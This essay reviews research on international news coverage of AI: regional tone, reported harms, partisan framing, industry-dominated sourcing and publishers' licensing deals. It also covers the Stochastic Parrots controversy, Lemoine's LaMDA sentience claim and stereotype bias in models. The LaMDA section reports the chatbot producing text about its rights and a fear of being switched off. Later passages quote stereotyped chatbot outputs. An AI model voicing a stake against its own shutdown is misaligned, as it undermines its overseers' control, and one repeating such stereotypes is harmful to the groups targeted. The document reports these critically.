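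The comparison group could show whether stories about other subjects were also gloomy, which worry about AI wouldn't explain. But every article in it came from a search for "AI", and the prompts asked how each one represented AI, even if it hardly mentioned the subject. It is unclear whether the models then rated the whole story or only a passing remark. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that their data can't establish causes, but in their abstract they attribute the pattern largely to a regional "negativity bias" rather than heightened concern about AI.

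Calling the North American coverage a "bias" also treats the other regions as the standard. The Chinese state owns China Daily, and a newspaper that seldom criticizes a technology its government promotes isn't obviously more accurate. The tone of North American coverage also varied by topic. Stories involving politics were the most negative, followed by media, entertainment and law, while stories about health care, computer chips, retail and finance were generally more positive. Specific worries, such as those about elections or writers' jobs, could therefore explain some of the negativity, alongside any general tendency toward negative coverage.

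The two language models often assigned different morals. On a measure of similarity between ranked lists, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means nothing in common, their most frequent keywords scored 0.32 for the top ten and 0.40 for the top hundred. With the first wording of the prompt, the coefficients imply that Gemini classed 65 per cent of North American stories as cautionary and GPT-4o classed 48 per cent. That difference is larger than the original gap between the regions. The comparison of regions is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because both models processed stories from every region and the 5-point gap appeared in some form with each. People who checked the keywords for 100 articles rated 96 per cent of GPT-4o's and 82 per cent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant.

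### Regulation in Canada, products in India

The subjects newspapers covered also differed by country. Xian and colleagues sorted English-language articles about language models by topic and compared the five countries with the most articles. Regulation and security was the largest topic in Canada (35 per cent), the United Kingdom (31 per cent) and Australia (22 per cent). In India, the largest topic by a wide margin was companies' development of the technology (38 per cent). In the United States, it was business uses (21 per cent).

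The American figure does not represent American newspapers well, because press releases made up roughly a third of the US items. The Indian figure may also partly reflect the choice of outlets, since two of the five largest Indian sources, Mint and the Financial Express, are business papers. Articles about regulation are also not necessarily alarmed. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) notes that Canadian media made AI look less controversial by often turning to experts who support it.

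Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared coverage in 12 countries in the Global North (roughly, the rich countries) and the Global South. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026), an article on why people use generative AI cautiously, summarizes their results. Most headlines were neutral, and negative ones outnumbered positive ones. Outlets in the North presented AI negatively in about 24 per cent of cases, more often than outlets in the South, which put more weight on innovation and less on ethics and privacy. This difference is in the same direction as the one Piper and Pearman found.

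British newspapers, which Piper and Pearman left out, appear to have covered the risks much as American ones did. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* (2025) counted hopes and fears in four countries' newspapers and found that the British and American ones focused on risks such as job loss, unlike the Chinese and Indian ones.

Singapore's government owns or supports the organizations behind the country's three largest local news sites. Until the end of 2022, 38 per cent of the sites' articles about chatbots and similar software led with the benefits, and only 2 per cent led with regulation or responsibility. In 2023 the share that led with regulation or responsibility rose to 12 per cent, and the share that led with risks roughly doubled to 19 per cent. Most of the earlier articles had been positive and most of the 2023 articles were neutral, but the share with a negative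 tone stayed at about 5 per cent. Greater attention to risks and regulation therefore doesn't always go with a negative tone as closely as it did in Piper and Pearman's data.

### The risks that newspapers reported in six countries

When newspapers reported harm from AI, the kinds of harm were much the same across countries. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o summarize every negative effect of AI that an article reported and sort the summaries into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o's sorting closely matched the researchers' on a test sample of 300.

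| Share of articles reporting each kind of harm | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 37% | 37% | 29% | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Deliberate misuse, such as fraud, propaganda and cyberattacks | 31% | 38% | 35% | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | 21% | 16% | 20% | 26% | 24% |
| Unsafe or unreliable AI systems | 20% | 19% | 15% | 14% | 21% | 18% |
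| Misinformation, including chatbots' errors | 20% | 18% | 16% | 22% | 15% | 19% |
| Loss of privacy and weak security | 14% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 15% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of human autonomy | 9% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 6% | 8% |

Among the 12,385 articles that reported some harm, deliberate misuse ranked first in the United Kingdom, India, Australia and Israel, though it led by only about one point in the United Kingdom. Economic, social and environmental harm ranked first in the United States and South Africa. Because the table covers only these articles, it can't show which country's newspapers were the most worried.

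The differences between countries were statistically significant in every category except privacy and security, but the figures for the smaller countries are uncertain. South Africa's 45 per cent is based on 206 articles, which gives it a margin of error of about 7 points either way. One outlet, the Daily Maverick, supplied 72 per cent of those articles, and the Jerusalem Post supplied 71 per cent of Israel's. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why discrimination and toxic content came up more often in these two countries, though they say they lack the local expertise to interpret each country's coverage. The unusual habits of a single newspaper in each country would explain the numbers equally well.

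The category "Unsafe or unreliable AI systems" covers risks as different as human extinction and software that makes mistakes. The same team counted threats to humanity separately in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of 27 countries over the same period. Such threats appeared in 7.2 per cent of the 16,312 articles that reported harm. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 per cent, and lowest in Africa. GPT-4o sorted harms less accurately in this study, so small differences between regions mean little.

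### Left and right

According to Allaham and colleagues, the Reuters Institute found in 2018 that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and geopolitics in their coverage of AI, while left-leaning ones stressed ethical issues such as discrimination and privacy. However, Roe and Perkins found no strong polarization in British headlines about AI from early 2023.

Allaham and colleagues grouped 69 US outlets by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places news sources on a scale from left to right. Outlets on the right covered deliberate misuse the most, in 43 per cent of their articles about harm, against 36 per cent on the left. They also reported discrimination and toxic content more often than outlets on the left (36 against 25 per cent), and economic, social and environmental harm less often (26 against 37 per cent). Centre-right outlets, many of them business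 publications such as Forbes and Fortune, reported this last kind of harm more than any other group, at 40 per cent. Outlets on the left and right covered misinformation about equally.

Right-wing outlets reported more discrimination than left-wing ones, but the two sides meant different things by it. Right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were skewed against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported on software that turned down mortgage applicants of colour, and on a woman who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her because facial recognition had wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect. The two sides also blamed different groups for misusing AI. Right-wing outlets blamed what they saw as a government out to "make AI woke", while left-wing outlets blamed extremists who used AI to spread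 claims of voter fraud. In Entman's terms, both sides named a similar problem but disagreed about who caused it and who suffered from it.

Left-wing and right-wing outlets also had different ideas of unsafe AI. Articles on the left dealt with chatbots whose safeguards users could easily break, while those on the right dealt with systems that might escape control or wipe out humanity. The pattern was similar in the study of 27 countries. Among articles about harm, threats to human existence appeared in 9.1 per cent of those from right-wing outlets and 6.8 per cent of those from left-wing outlets. Environmental damage appeared in 0.7 per cent of the right-wing articles and 2.4 per cent of the left-wing ones.

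These results describe partisan websites better than newspapers. Right-wing outlets supplied only about 6 per cent of the US articles, and three-quarters of those came from Hot Air, NewsBusters and The Daily Caller. NewsBusters alone supplied a quarter of the right-wing articles. It is devoted to criticizing what its writers see as liberal bias in the media, which helps explain its interest in biased chatbots. On the left, more than a third of the articles came from Mashable, a technology and culture site. The New York Times and The Washington Post were in the centre-left group, together with Business Insider and CNBC. The results are also weak evidence of the outlets' wording, because GPT-4o summarized the harms instead of copying them out. A phrase like "make AI woke" may therefore be GPT-4o's and not the outlet's.

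### American and British papers as a guide to the world

Much of the international evidence is mostly American and British. The two countries supplied 82 per cent of the articles in the six-country study, so its overall averages mainly describe coverage there. Relying on English-language papers is also a limitation, because in India or the Gulf they reach only some readers. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* also points out that ideas about the term "artificial intelligence" vary between languages and cultures.

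Studies that include other languages suggest that American caution wasn't universal. *A computational mapping of global digital discourse on ChatGPT* covers 141,509 articles in more than 100 languages from the two years after ChatGPT's launch, and describes a general trend towards cautious optimism. Bárbara Mota studied 6,829 articles about AI and politics from 2010 to 2024 in twelve newspapers, half from the North and half from the South. According to Freie Universität Berlin (2026), she found that the two regions' newspapers told fundamentally different stories about AI. The contrast persisted in 2025, when coverage was cautious in Europe but presented AI as an opportunity for development in the Middle East and North Africa, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, which reports a commercial media-monitoring firm's results.

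Critical reporting also appeared outside rich countries. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found a more critical approach than expected from earlier research, despite an evident fascination with systems like ChatGPT.

American and British papers are a better guide to which harms the world's newspapers discussed than to how worried those newspapers were. Economic harm and deliberate misuse were the two most common kinds of harm discussed in five of the six countries that Allaham and colleagues compared. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* describes similar hopes and fears in all four countries it covers, but the emphasis varied with each country's political and economic stakes in AI. The New York Times was cautious,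 while Delhi papers were more likely to present AI as a source of new products and growth.

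## Who was quoted, and what newspapers had at stake

Reporters usually hear about AI from people with a stake in it. A company launches a chatbot or a group of scientists issues a warning, and a reporter has a few hours to find someone who can explain what it means. The quickest option is to call someone who has given the paper a good quote before. If nobody with a different view answers in time, the reporter frames the article around the company's or the scientists' own account of the problem.

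The open letter of March 2023 gave reporters three of the four parts of a frame in Entman's definition: a problem (AI systems that nobody could understand or control), a cause (a race between laboratories) and a remedy (a six-month pause). *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) says that news reports centred on the letter's warning of "profound risks to society". Yoshua Bengio, a prominent Canadian computer scientist who had signed the letter, added that AI could destabilize democracy.

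Vicsek and colleagues recorded who spoke in a set of articles from three leading American papers, all published before ChatGPT was released. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers, whether they worked for a company or a university. The choice of sources may not have caused the difference, though. An editor might accept one source for a short, cheerful piece about a new product but ask for several when the subject is contentious.

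### A small circle of experts and reporters

Before generative AI became front-page news, British and American reporters relied on very few academics. For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues took the 150 most cited AI scholars in each country and counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets mentioned each one between 1980 and September 2019.

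| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most mentioned scholars: share of news mentions | 76.9% | 70% |
| The same ten: share of academic citations | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Scholars with industry ties: share of news mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| The same scholars: share of academic citations | 15% | 19.3% |
| Women among the 150 scholars | 10 | 8 |
| Women: share of news mentions | 1.4% | 11.4% |
| Scholars with no news mentions | 61.7% | 56% |

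Scholars' academic standing had little to do with how often newspapers mentioned them. The ten scholars whom other academics cited most received only 7.5 per cent of the British mentions and 3.6 per cent of the American ones. The strongest predictor of mentions was having ties to a company. Scholars with such ties received roughly 35 times as many mentions in the UK and 21 times as many in the US, although Brennen and colleagues warn that these estimates are very uncertain. They also point out that being well known could lead to the ties, since technology companies hire academics who are already prominent. One British journalist told them that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory.

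Later writers sometimes overstate these results. Ryazanov and colleagues write that ten scholars take up 70 per cent of "the media space", but the figure is their share of the mentions of 150 academics, which excludes executives, politicians and everyone else. In an earlier British study by the same institute, about 17 per cent of the sources in articles on AI were academics and 33 per cent came from industry.

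Ryazanov and colleagues also describe a bias against female experts, who make up 6 per cent of the sample. But the sample consists of the most cited scholars, so that figure reflects who was prominent in the field rather than whom reporters chose. Women received 6.7 per cent of the mentions, slightly more than their share of the sample. British outlets mentioned them far less than that share would suggest, but American outlets mentioned them more. Each country's sample includes only eight or ten women, so one famous woman can change the result.

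The interviews in the Reuters Institute's study help explain why newspapers kept quoting the same people. Finding a new expert takes time, and the new expert may say nothing usable. One technology journalist admitted that reporters stick for too long with anyone who has "a plausible manner and speaks well". Some journalists also took quotes from other papers' articles or from press releases, so a scholar quoted in one story was likely to appear in several more. Companies also made themselves easy to reach, and one reporter estimated that at least one email mentioning AI arrived every day.

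Dandurand and colleagues found a similar circle in Canada when they analysed newspaper coverage from 2012 to 2021 and interviewed journalists who had written it. Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Papers mentioned the physicist Stephen Hawking 71 times, more than any other critic of AI, though his death in 2018 limited the count. Social scientists were almost absent. One journalist asked who could be better placed to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it".

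The researchers object that the people making AI were also promoting it. Many Canadian AI scientists ran companies or split their time between public laboratories and large technology firms, and some held posts in organizations that distribute public research money. The federal government had committed more than a billion dollars to AI, yet newspapers paid little attention to where the money went. Reporters who asked leading scientists about the future of AI were therefore also asking people who benefited from that policy, usually without telling readers.

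Dandurand and colleagues published their summary in April 2023 and named Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the scientists who advocate for AI in interviews. Bengio had already signed the open letter by then, and Hinton left Google and began warning of AI's dangers the following month. Reporters still called the same people, who were now alarmed. Relying on insiders therefore makes coverage favourable or alarmed depending on what they currently think, and gives outsiders little chance to correct them either way.

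Nguyen and Hekman counted 1,098 authors behind the 3,098 articles in their study of four outlets, but a handful of reporters, whom they call "A.I. alpha journalists," wrote much of the coverage. One of the most prolific, Cade Metz, wrote close to 200 articles for Wired and The New York Times, about one in six of the articles the study took from those two outlets. The Guardian's coverage was spread more evenly, with few writers contributing more than 20 articles. Writers moved between the American outlets, but hardly any wrote for both The Guardian and an American one.

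This concentration has advantages, because a reporter who has covered AI for ten years knows more people to call and is more likely to notice when a company presents old work as new. The Reuters Institute's study cites earlier research showing that official sources gain influence when generalists cover science and technology. When AI coverage multiplied in early 2023, editors must have assigned many of the extra stories to reporters who had never written about the subject and who most needed someone else to explain it.

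### Whom newspapers quoted after ChatGPT

Reported speech became more common in articles about AI after ChatGPT's launch. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before the launch with the six months after it. In the later period, they found more sentences about AI with a word such as "said" or "reported", even allowing for the growth in coverage. The share of words for leaders, such as "CEO", also grew. After reading 50 examples of each, they concluded that experts, executives and politicians had become more prominent.

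Reported speech also rose because reporters had begun to quote chatbots. A sentence reporting what ChatGPT "said" counts the same as one reporting what a professor said. The count of leaders is also imprecise, because a mention of "CEO" counts whether the chief executive explains the technology, announces a product or only appears in the background. So the figures show that powerful people appeared more often in articles, but not whose view of AI prevailed.

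*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 per cent worked in the commercial technology industry. The other 33 per cent came from government, universities, charities and all other sectors. Industry also accounted for 61 per cent of the people mentioned, while civil society organizations accounted for 3.5 per cent.

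Barakat also looked at how the articles introduced people. Several called industry employees "AI experts", while another described a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, as an "outside expert". One article reported that "civil society groups and academics" had warned about lost jobs, disinformation and disrupted elections, but didn't name any of the groups or academics. Such wording makes company staff seem more central to the subject than everyone else, even when the professor knows as much as they do.

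The 67 per cent is weaker evidence of industry influence than it looks. Much AI news is about companies, and fair reporters have to ask those companies for their side. Executives who warn about AI and engineers who criticize their employers also count as industry voices. Barakat gives neither the number of articles nor any measure of agreement between coders. One of her examples is also debatable. She faults an article about a failed lawsuit by X, formerly Twitter, against a group that researches online hate, because the reporter quoted the group's head and then moved on to Elon Musk's other lawsuits. But Musk owned X, which had brought the case, so his other lawsuits were relevant.

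In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) used content analysis to study coverage in The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. They examined whom the newspapers quoted, which cultural, social, economic and political effects of generative AI they described, which ethical concerns came up, and whom the newspapers held responsible for creating and solving them. The newspapers described societal and economic effects most often, and placed responsibility on society more often than on individuals.

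Suppose a pupil hands in an essay written by a chatbot. A reporter who places responsibility on the individual will write about a dishonest pupil and perhaps a careless teacher. One who places it on society will ask about school rules, the law and the firms that sell the software. The societal approach better suits a technology that millions of people started using within weeks, but it can leave unclear who is to blame. A reporter can write that "society needs to decide" without naming anyone who should act. Papers preferred societal explanations, but that doesn't show how often they blamed AI companies.

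Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, who had received many requests from reporters, thought they too seldom blamed the companies. Burrell told the Columbia Journalism Review that reporters had largely overlooked the concentration of money and power among the few people funding and building generative AI.

### The charge that reporters repeated company claims

Critics inside and outside journalism accused reporters of repeating what companies told them. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told CJR that coverage tended to follow companies' accounts of what the technology would do. Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, argued in Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* that reporters who pick up whatever a model's producer has said "end up becoming a PR machine themselves".

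*A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) contains the most detailed version of the charge and appeared two months before ChatGPT. The two Princeton computer scientists read more than 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times and two technology sites, and sorted the faults they found into four groups: misleading comparisons between AI and people, exaggerated or false claims, uncritical use of self-interested sources, and neglect of limitations. They explain some of the examples more fully in Normal Tech's *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*.

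Their longest example is a New York Times feature from December 2019 about Bakpax, a program for marking schoolwork. They counted 19 problems in its 1,500 words. Almost all the sources were company spokespeople. The article described a system that "teaches itself how to score", but the program only compared pupils' answers with correct ones that someone had entered. The reporter also used phrases from the company's publicity, such as the claim that it could "read students' handwriting". As evidence that machine learning raises pupils' performance, the article cited a study that never mentions machine learning. It also left out the history of failed educational software. Bakpax itself later closed, in May 2022.

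A CNN article from September 2019 quoted an independent expert but left the expert's main point until near the end. The headline said that AI might be as good as medical specialists at diagnosing disease. The underlying study was a review, which found that fewer than 1 per cent of papers on such tools followed sound reporting practices. The expert told CNN that the real story was the "shoddy" general standard of testing, but a reader who stopped halfway would have learned nearly the opposite.

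A Financial Times article from November 2021 had a similar problem. It covered software for supervising students remotely during exams, and quoted almost nobody except the product's makers. By then students, charities and American senators had protested against this kind of software because of bias and surveillance, so critics would have been easy to find.

These cases show what uncritical reporting looks like, but not how common it was, because Kapoor and Narayanan don't say how many of the articles had each fault. Nearly all their examples are also about older kinds of AI. One exception is an April 2022 New York Times Magazine article on language models, in which the writer attributed the objections of the linguist Emily Bender and others to "some skeptics". As with Barakat's "outside expert", the label makes it easier for readers to treat a substantive argument as a matter of temperament.

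Some entries on the list also look weaker now. Kapoor and Narayanan criticize The New York Times for stating in February 2021 that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". They were right that the article offered no evidence, but the prediction came true within two years. The last fault they list, calling AI a "black box" that nobody can understand, is disputable for language models, because even their engineers often can't explain a particular answer. This item is meant to keep attention on the developers, who chose what to build and how to test it, and that advice holds even if the models are hard to understand.

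Several broader studies support the charge for the years before ChatGPT. In its 2018 study of British coverage, the Reuters Institute found that articles often presented AI products as good solutions to problems from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether something else would work better. Twelve per cent of the articles mentioned Musk. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who then directed the institute and had worked on its research, reviewed the evidence in Nieman Lab's *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024). He concluded that industry sources led the coverage and that reporters often took their claims at face value. He also cites a separate review of 30 studies, which found that coverage mostly evaluated AI positively and emphasised economics. Nielsen acknowledges that most of this research predates the boom in generative AI.

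### Critical stories and the pressures on newsrooms

Reporters also published some of the most damaging information about AI companies. The Pulitzer Center guide *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence*, which Kapoor wrote with two journalists in July 2023, credits some reporters with "amazing work" in holding the companies accountable but says many others struggled. CJR found that reporters had looked into bias, misinformation and the possibilities for regulation. The University of Manchester presents its study of three leading newspapers as qualifying the idea that journalists hyped AI.

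Even the critics depended on this reporting. When Dandurand and colleagues write of exploitation linked to AI, they cite a Time magazine investigation into Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI. When they say the open letter was partly about hyping "responsible AI", they cite a Los Angeles Times columnist's argument that companies selling AI want people to fear it. They may still be right that such matters received too little attention, because a newspaper can publish one excellent investigation and forty routine product stories in the same month, and readers will see more of the product stories.

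Many technologists made the opposite complaint. According to Nielsen, computer scientists in industry often say privately that coverage is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Ryan Heath, then at the news site Axios, defended critical coverage in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, saying that "there's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI". He also accepted that frightening stories attract more clicks, which gives publishers a commercial reason to run them.

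Both complaints can be fair because the same pressures produce both kinds of article. Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, attributed the breathless coverage to falling advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the pursuit of search traffic. A reporter who must publish several stories a day can rewrite a company's announcement or a famous scientist's prediction of disaster in about an hour. Investigating how a company trains its model might take months, and the resulting article may attract fewer readers.

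### Licensing deals and a lawsuit

Newspapers also had money at stake. AI companies wanted large amounts of well-edited text, and news publishers owned archives of it. In July 2023 the Associated Press, a news agency that supplies reports to papers around the world, licensed part of its archive to OpenAI. In December OpenAI agreed to pay Axel Springer, the German publisher of Bild, Politico and Business Insider, for the right to train models on its articles and summarize them in ChatGPT.

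On 27 December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build products that compete with it as a source of information. OpenAI argued that training on published material is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. In April 2025 a federal judge let the main copyright claims go ahead.

Other publishers sold AI companies the right to use their articles. News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed an agreement with OpenAI in 2024, and The Guardian and The Washington Post did the same in 2025. The New York Times also licensed its articles that year, but to Amazon rather than the companies it was suing.

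These arrangements create opposing conflicts of interest. A publisher with a licensing deal earns money from a company that its reporters cover. A publisher that is suing an AI company benefits if people see that company as a thief. The New York Times has been in both positions at once. Every newspaper also has reason to fear that people will read an AI summary and never visit its site. Roughly 60 per cent of Americans read the AI summaries in search engines, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center report cited in *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News* (Voitl and Roth, 2026).

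The deals can't explain the first wave of coverage. The Associated Press signed its agreement more than seven months after ChatGPT's launch, and The New York Times sued in the last week of 2023. Publishers may have been negotiating or worrying about their archives before then, but any payments could only have affected coverage late that year or afterwards.

No study appears to have tested whether licensing deals or the lawsuit changed what newspapers printed about AI. The articles Barakat studied come from the first three months after The New York Times sued, when two-thirds of the people the paper quoted still worked in the technology industry. That doesn't suggest the paper shut the industry out, but without the same count for 2023, there is no way to tell whether its choice of sources had changed. A useful test would compare how coverage changed at papers that signed deals with how it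 changed at similar papers that didn't. The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times would be an obvious first pair, since the Journal's owner licensed its articles to OpenAI while the Times was suing the company.

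## Warnings from AI researchers about bias and machines that seem to think

The best-known academic warning about language models made the news two years before ChatGPT, when Google clashed with one of its researchers over publishing it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that engineers were building ever larger language models without giving enough thought to the risks. Emily Bender teaches linguistics at the University of Washington. Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

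### A research paper and two lost jobs

Bender and colleagues trace bias in language models partly to who writes on the internet. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2, an early language model, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Other surveys found women and girls made up 8.8 to 15 per cent of Wikipedia's contributors. Filtering the text can make the imbalance worse. The engineers who built one large collection removed every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them sexual, and so probably lost many pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other.

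A model trained on such text learns the associations in it. One study the paper cites found that Google's BERT linked phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Other associations are harder to notice, such as the phrase "woman doctor", which implies that doctors are normally men. People publish the model's output, others read it, and developers may use it to train the next model.

The paper's other main warning is that people assume a mind behind any fluent text, because they are used to language that comes from someone who means something by it. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without reference to meaning. They call it a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). One of their examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after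 Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". A clumsier translation might have made the police suspicious of the software.

They also objected to the energy used in training, and to research effort going into larger models instead of smaller, better documented ones. One study they cited estimated that training a model with an especially demanding method emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person.

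Google and Gebru gave different accounts of how she left in December 2020. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication", partly because it left out recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. He said Gebru had threatened to resign unless Google met certain conditions, and Fortune (2020) reported him as saying that the company had accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her over an email to colleagues in which she accused the company of claiming to support diversity without acting on it. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), she had asked to negotiate a leaving date when she returned from holiday, but lost access to her work email before then. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she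 had broken its conduct and security rules.

Reporters covered the dispute first and the paper second. In The New York Times, Metz and Wakabayashi (2020) opened with a respected researcher who said Google had fired her after she criticized its minority hiring and the biases in AI. MIT Technology Review obtained a draft from Bender and went through the four main risks it identified. Without the dispute, a conference paper with 128 references would probably have received less attention.

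Language models have since become much better at reasoning than the phrases "stochastic parrot" and "haphazardly stitching" suggest, but the warnings that came with them still apply. However well a model reasons, it can learn a stereotype, and a reader can mistake its output for a person's sincere opinion.

### The engineer who believed a chatbot was sentient

The warning about readers seemed to come true on 11 June 2022. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), in The Washington Post, reported that Blake Lemoine believed Google's language model LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. Google had assigned him to test whether LaMDA produced discriminatory or hateful language. During those tests, the chatbot began to produce text about its rights and personhood, and later about a deep fear of being turned off. Google's managers examined his evidence and rejected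 it. The company then put him on paid leave for breaking confidentiality, after he had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoken to a representative of a congressional committee.

Nitasha Tiku also tried LaMDA. When she asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered that it was an "AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that she had got a robot's answer because she had treated it like a robot. She followed his advice on how to phrase her questions, and the conversation became fluent. Her test is better evidence than Lemoine's transcripts, because it showed that the answers depended on how someone asked. Lemoine said he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person.

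Tiku quoted Google's denial and Mitchell, as well as Bender, who said that people "haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind" behind a machine's words. But the headline and much of the article were about Lemoine, his religious upbringing and his half-built Lego sets. The story therefore left open whether the chatbot was sentient, although almost no expert considered this an open question. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, found that nearly all the prominent AI researchers who commented on Twitter rejected the claim. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it "nonsense on stilts". Transcripts could hardly have settled the matter, since a model trained on human conversations would produce plausible sentences about fearing death whether or not it felt anything.

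The researchers disagreed about who was to blame for Lemoine's mistake. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the mistake showed how easily people confuse creativity, intelligence and consciousness, but he didn't think his company's statements had contributed. Bender replied sarcastically that a company claiming to approach human-level AI apparently believed it had no influence on what people thought of chatbots. Four months earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had tweeted that large language models may be "slightly conscious".

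Six days after Tiku's report, Gebru and Mitchell (2022) wrote in a guest opinion essay in the Post, *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient*, that Lemoine's claim was exactly what they had predicted. They argued that companies profit when people see intelligence in their products, and that calling a product sentient makes any harm seem to be the work of an independent being instead of the company that built it. They also criticized the press for having "too often embraced the hype". The essay supplied a frame, in Entman's sense, that the news report lacked. The problem was a misleading product, the cause was companies' interest in exaggeration, and the remedy was to build systems for specific tasks and hold their makers accountable. That month Bender also argued in The Guardian that human-like programs abuse people's empathy.

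Gebru and Mitchell were right that someone would make this mistake, but one engineer's belief was not evidence of how common the mistake would be. Their evidence on prejudice was stronger. They cited a study in which researchers asked GPT-3 to continue the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the results contained phrases about violence.

They also argued in their essay that talk of sentience distracted people from such problems, and others agreed. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher, told Vice that the discussion felt like "a well-calibrated distraction" that helped technology companies. Critics later made the same objection to warnings of human extinction.

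Lemoine also complained about bias, but those complaints received less attention. According to *No, the Google AI isn't sentient* (2022), he told Wired in June that he had found "plenty" of harmful biases in LaMDA, but that Google's team had repaired them well. He was harsher after Google fired him, calling the chatbot "pretty racist" and the company's AI ethics a "fig leaf" in Business Insider's *An engineer who was fired by Google* (2022).

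In *Google's AI chatbot*, Prater (2022) repeats Lemoine's examples of bias. When Lemoine asked LaMDA to imitate a Black man from Georgia, it suggested going for fried chicken and waffles. When he asked how religious groups differed, it said that Muslims were more violent than Christians. Google answered that LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews. Two answers can't show how often a chatbot produces stereotypes, and a request to imitate a Black man almost invites one. Still, Lemoine was describing the work Google had employed him to do, and he was better placed to judge that than whether software has feelings.

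### How software learns a stereotype

Suppose that 70 per cent of the sentences about surgeons in a model's training text call the surgeon "he" and the rest "she". The model will learn to give "he" a probability of about 0.7. If the software picks words in proportion to their probabilities, it will call about 70 per cent of surgeons "he", as in the training text. If it always picks the most likely word, it will call every surgeon "he", exaggerating the skew even though the model learned it accurately.

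Image generators learn from pictures with captions. Most gradually turn random noise into a picture that fits the user's prompt. A prompt such as "a lawyer" doesn't specify gender, age, skin colour or clothing, but the picture has to show all of them, so the generator fills them in with whatever usually accompanied the word in training. *GLEaN* (2026) found dolls and sexualized costumes among the pictures of nurses used to train Stable Diffusion. Its tests suggest that image generators learn much more than a typical face, including settings, social roles and emotions.

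Bias in image generators can depend on their settings as well as their training data. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) tested some of the settings that control each step from noise to picture, using Stable Diffusion and the word "lawyer". Changing them could make the gender skew larger or smaller without any new training. Developers can also create a skew by filtering the training data. OpenAI removed sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data because they could harm women, but the generator then produced fewer pictures of women overall, as Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reported.

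Chatbots go through another stage of training, in which people rate possible answers and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This can reduce prejudice, but it also lets the raters, and the company that writes their instructions, influence what the chatbot says about contested subjects.

### Journalists test the image generators

The first reports on bias in DALL-E 2 relied on OpenAI's account. Vox illustrated the problem with pictures of lawyers and flight attendants taken from the company's published list of risks. Only about 400 people could use the generator at the time, so few journalists could check for themselves. Brundage told Vox that nobody in the industry had a foolproof answer to bias. Vox questioned whether OpenAI should have released the system at all.

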